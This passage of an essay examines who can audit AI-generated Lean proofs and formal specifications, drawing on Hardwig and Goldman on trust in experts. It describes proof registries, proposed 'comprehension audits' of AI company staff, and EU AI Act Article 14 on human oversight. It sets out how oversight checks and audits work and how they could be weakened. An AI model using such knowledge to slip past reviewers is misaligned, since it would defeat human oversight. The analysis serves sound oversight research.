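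Far fewer of these people could audit a given theorem. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many people now producing Lean proofs with AI are relatively new to the language and may not know the pitfalls of trusting a proof because it compiles. Experienced users also need to know the subject. If 20,000 people read Lean well and one in 200 of them (a made-up figure) knew a particular branch of advanced mathematics, a theorem in that branch would have 100 possible auditors. This shows how Lean can be popular while Kallel and El Louadi still find hardly anyone qualified to judge a result about von Neumann algebras.

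Other proof assistants seem to have fewer users. A 2022 survey of Rocq (then Coq) users received 466 responses, though many users presumably didn't answer. De Moura notes that Lean ranks near established but minor programming languages in a popularity index based on GitHub and Stack Overflow activity, while Rocq is at the bottom. There seems to be no comparable count for temporal logic. Far more people can read an assertion in Python, but the programmers in Kaufman's experiment could all read Python and still missed half the errors.

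Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people have the rarer skill of writing proofs about large programs. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a day per line of code. AI can now do much of this proof writing, so specialists have more time to read specifications, but they also have many more to read.

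Using AI may also change how the next specialists learn. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average weren't significantly faster. Lean may be different because its kernel flags errors in learners' proofs as they work, but it doesn't detect when they have misread a definition.

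### Relying on a reader one can't check

So few people can read a formal trace that nearly everyone who uses one has to take someone's word for part of it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. They don't need the expert's evidence, which they may be unable to understand.

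Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowing something requires having all the evidence for it, none of them knew that the paper's results were true. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

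People can rely on an expert who relies on another expert, but Hardwig insists that the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence. For a Lean proof, the chain can end with a kernel that others can rerun to check the steps, but a person still has to read the definitions to check what the theorem means. It seems possible that nobody has carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups. If so, everyone who trusts them because "the experts have looked" is relying on a check that nobody has done.

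Hardwig thought laypeople could do little to check an expert for themselves. They can expose only the obvious frauds by asking good questions, and consulting other experts only adds to the people they have to trust. They can raise an objection but must let the expert judge whether it is a good one. The main exception is that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who stands to gain from the answer or is covering for colleagues. Evidence of such motives matters less to other experts, because they can test the argument itself.

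In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replied that lay trust doesn't have to be so blind. When two experts disagree, a novice can consider their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their possible biases and their track records. Even a novice who can't follow the arguments may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some evidence of who knows more.

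One objection is that recognising a good answer takes expertise. Suppose one specialist complains that the Lean version of Bhargava's theorem adds the hypothesis n ≥ 3, and another replies that the published theorem is false without it. A listener who knows no algebra can't tell whether the reply settles the matter or just sounds confident. Goldman concedes that a quick, smooth answer is a poor guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give one without knowing much.

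Formal traces offer a partial way around this problem. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can judge whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can too. "This formula is safe" is esoteric. But if a specialist produces a run in which the robot drives at somebody, and software confirms that the run obeys the formula, the manager can see the danger without deciding which specialist is the better logician. So the manager could hire a second specialist to look for dangerous runs that the first one's formula allows, and pay a bonus for each one found.

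If the attacker finds nothing, the manager still has to know how good the attacker is. Specialists don't automatically build a track record in this work, because a misformalisation can go unnoticed for years. Someone could create a record by giving them rules with planted faults and counting the faults they find. That would be better than relying on credentials or on confidence, which was a poor guide in Siu's experiment.

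More opinions help only if they add information. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and doubts that a large following makes the guru's opinion more credible. Similarly, if ten specialists approve a Lean statement after reading the same English summary, a mistake in the summary could mislead them all. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's reason depends on a principle that isn't true in general. For instance, a specialist who copies a colleague's verdict may have chosen that colleague carefully, which would make the agreement worth something, though much less than a separate reading of the definitions.

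### Publishing the statement

Outsiders need to find a statement before they can challenge it. *Palomar*, an announcement on Tao's blog What's new, introduced a public registry of Lean proofs in August 2026, because people who aren't experts in Lean have trouble telling whether a project proves what its authors say. The registry requires authors to put the statement in a file separate from the proof, with an explanation of each definition it needs, in at most 1,000 lines. It then runs comparator and several independent kernels on the submission.

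According to Palomar's instructions, passing these checks doesn't show that the statement is faithful to its source. The limit of 1,000 lines also doesn't cover definitions imported from approved libraries, including Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library behind Axiom's theorem, so a short file could depend on thousands of lines of definitions that few people have read. However, Palomar displays a prominent notice when a statement uses Tau Ceti.

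GasStationManager runs a smaller registry, VibeRegistry, where human experts can sign off on formal statements. A layperson can see from the signature which expert is at the end of Hardwig's chain, but not how carefully that expert read the statement.

### Testing the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers now leave fewer comments per line of code. They propose "comprehension audits" for leading AI companies to test understanding directly. Some researchers at these companies say they have stopped reading what their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

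Independent auditors working inside the company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. After studying the code and records, they would question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or answer for them. The auditors would try to find out what the staff understood when they approved the work, so anything learned later to prepare for the questions shouldn't count.

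The proposal sets three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, what the software does, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, which staff need to understand only as well as the rest of the industry does |

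Each question needs an adequate answer from at least one team member. The team can therefore pass even if no member understands everything, much as Hardwig's physicists could know something together.

One critical gap would be enough to fail the audit. The company would then have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team closed the gap and the auditors confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the department responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. The company could not discipline individuals for failing, since they might otherwise hide what they didn't know.

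Auditors can check only a sample. If a quarter of all the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or a little under 1%. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance of finding one. Finding one failure doesn't reveal the others, but it would give auditors a reason to look harder.

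Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months. Excluding training and setting up access, the auditors would spend about 1,000 hours and the company 150, or roughly 45 auditor hours and seven company hours per audit. A binding scheme could burden a company far more if a failed audit delayed a major release.

Nobody has tried the proposed audits yet. If a pilot found few gaps, this might mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors were bad at finding gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot's results wouldn't show which. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access would have a reason to be lenient, the sort of motive that Hardwig thought could justify a layperson's distrust. The proposal's strongest remedy is to make audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.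 Even the prospect of an audit might help, since a 1996 experiment found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision.

Miranda would not require a team to understand the formal proof for its software. Under the audit's grading guide, staff should explain how the software should behave, including in unusual cases, and say what they asked for and what they got. A team with a verified program could probably do this without reading the proof, but not if it had read only an English summary of the theorem.

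These audits test the people responsible for the work, not the public. A pass would be evidence that somebody at the company understood the system when approving it, but wouldn't show that its users, or a supervisor watching it on a warehouse floor, could understand it.

### What Article 14 requires

As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them in use can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations.

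The requirement doesn't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's guide to the proposed changes, lists human oversight among the duties the Commission wanted to postpone, and the EU has since adopted them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment and education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws, start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

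Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify clearly how much overseers have to understand. If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, a supervisor who knew that it stops for people would understand one of its capabilities, and knowing that it may set off again while the person is still there would mean understanding a limitation. The manufacturer could test supervisors' understanding by showing them ten short runs and asking which ones the robot's rules allow, whether it had supplied the formula or an English version. The Act doesn't set such a test or a pass mark.
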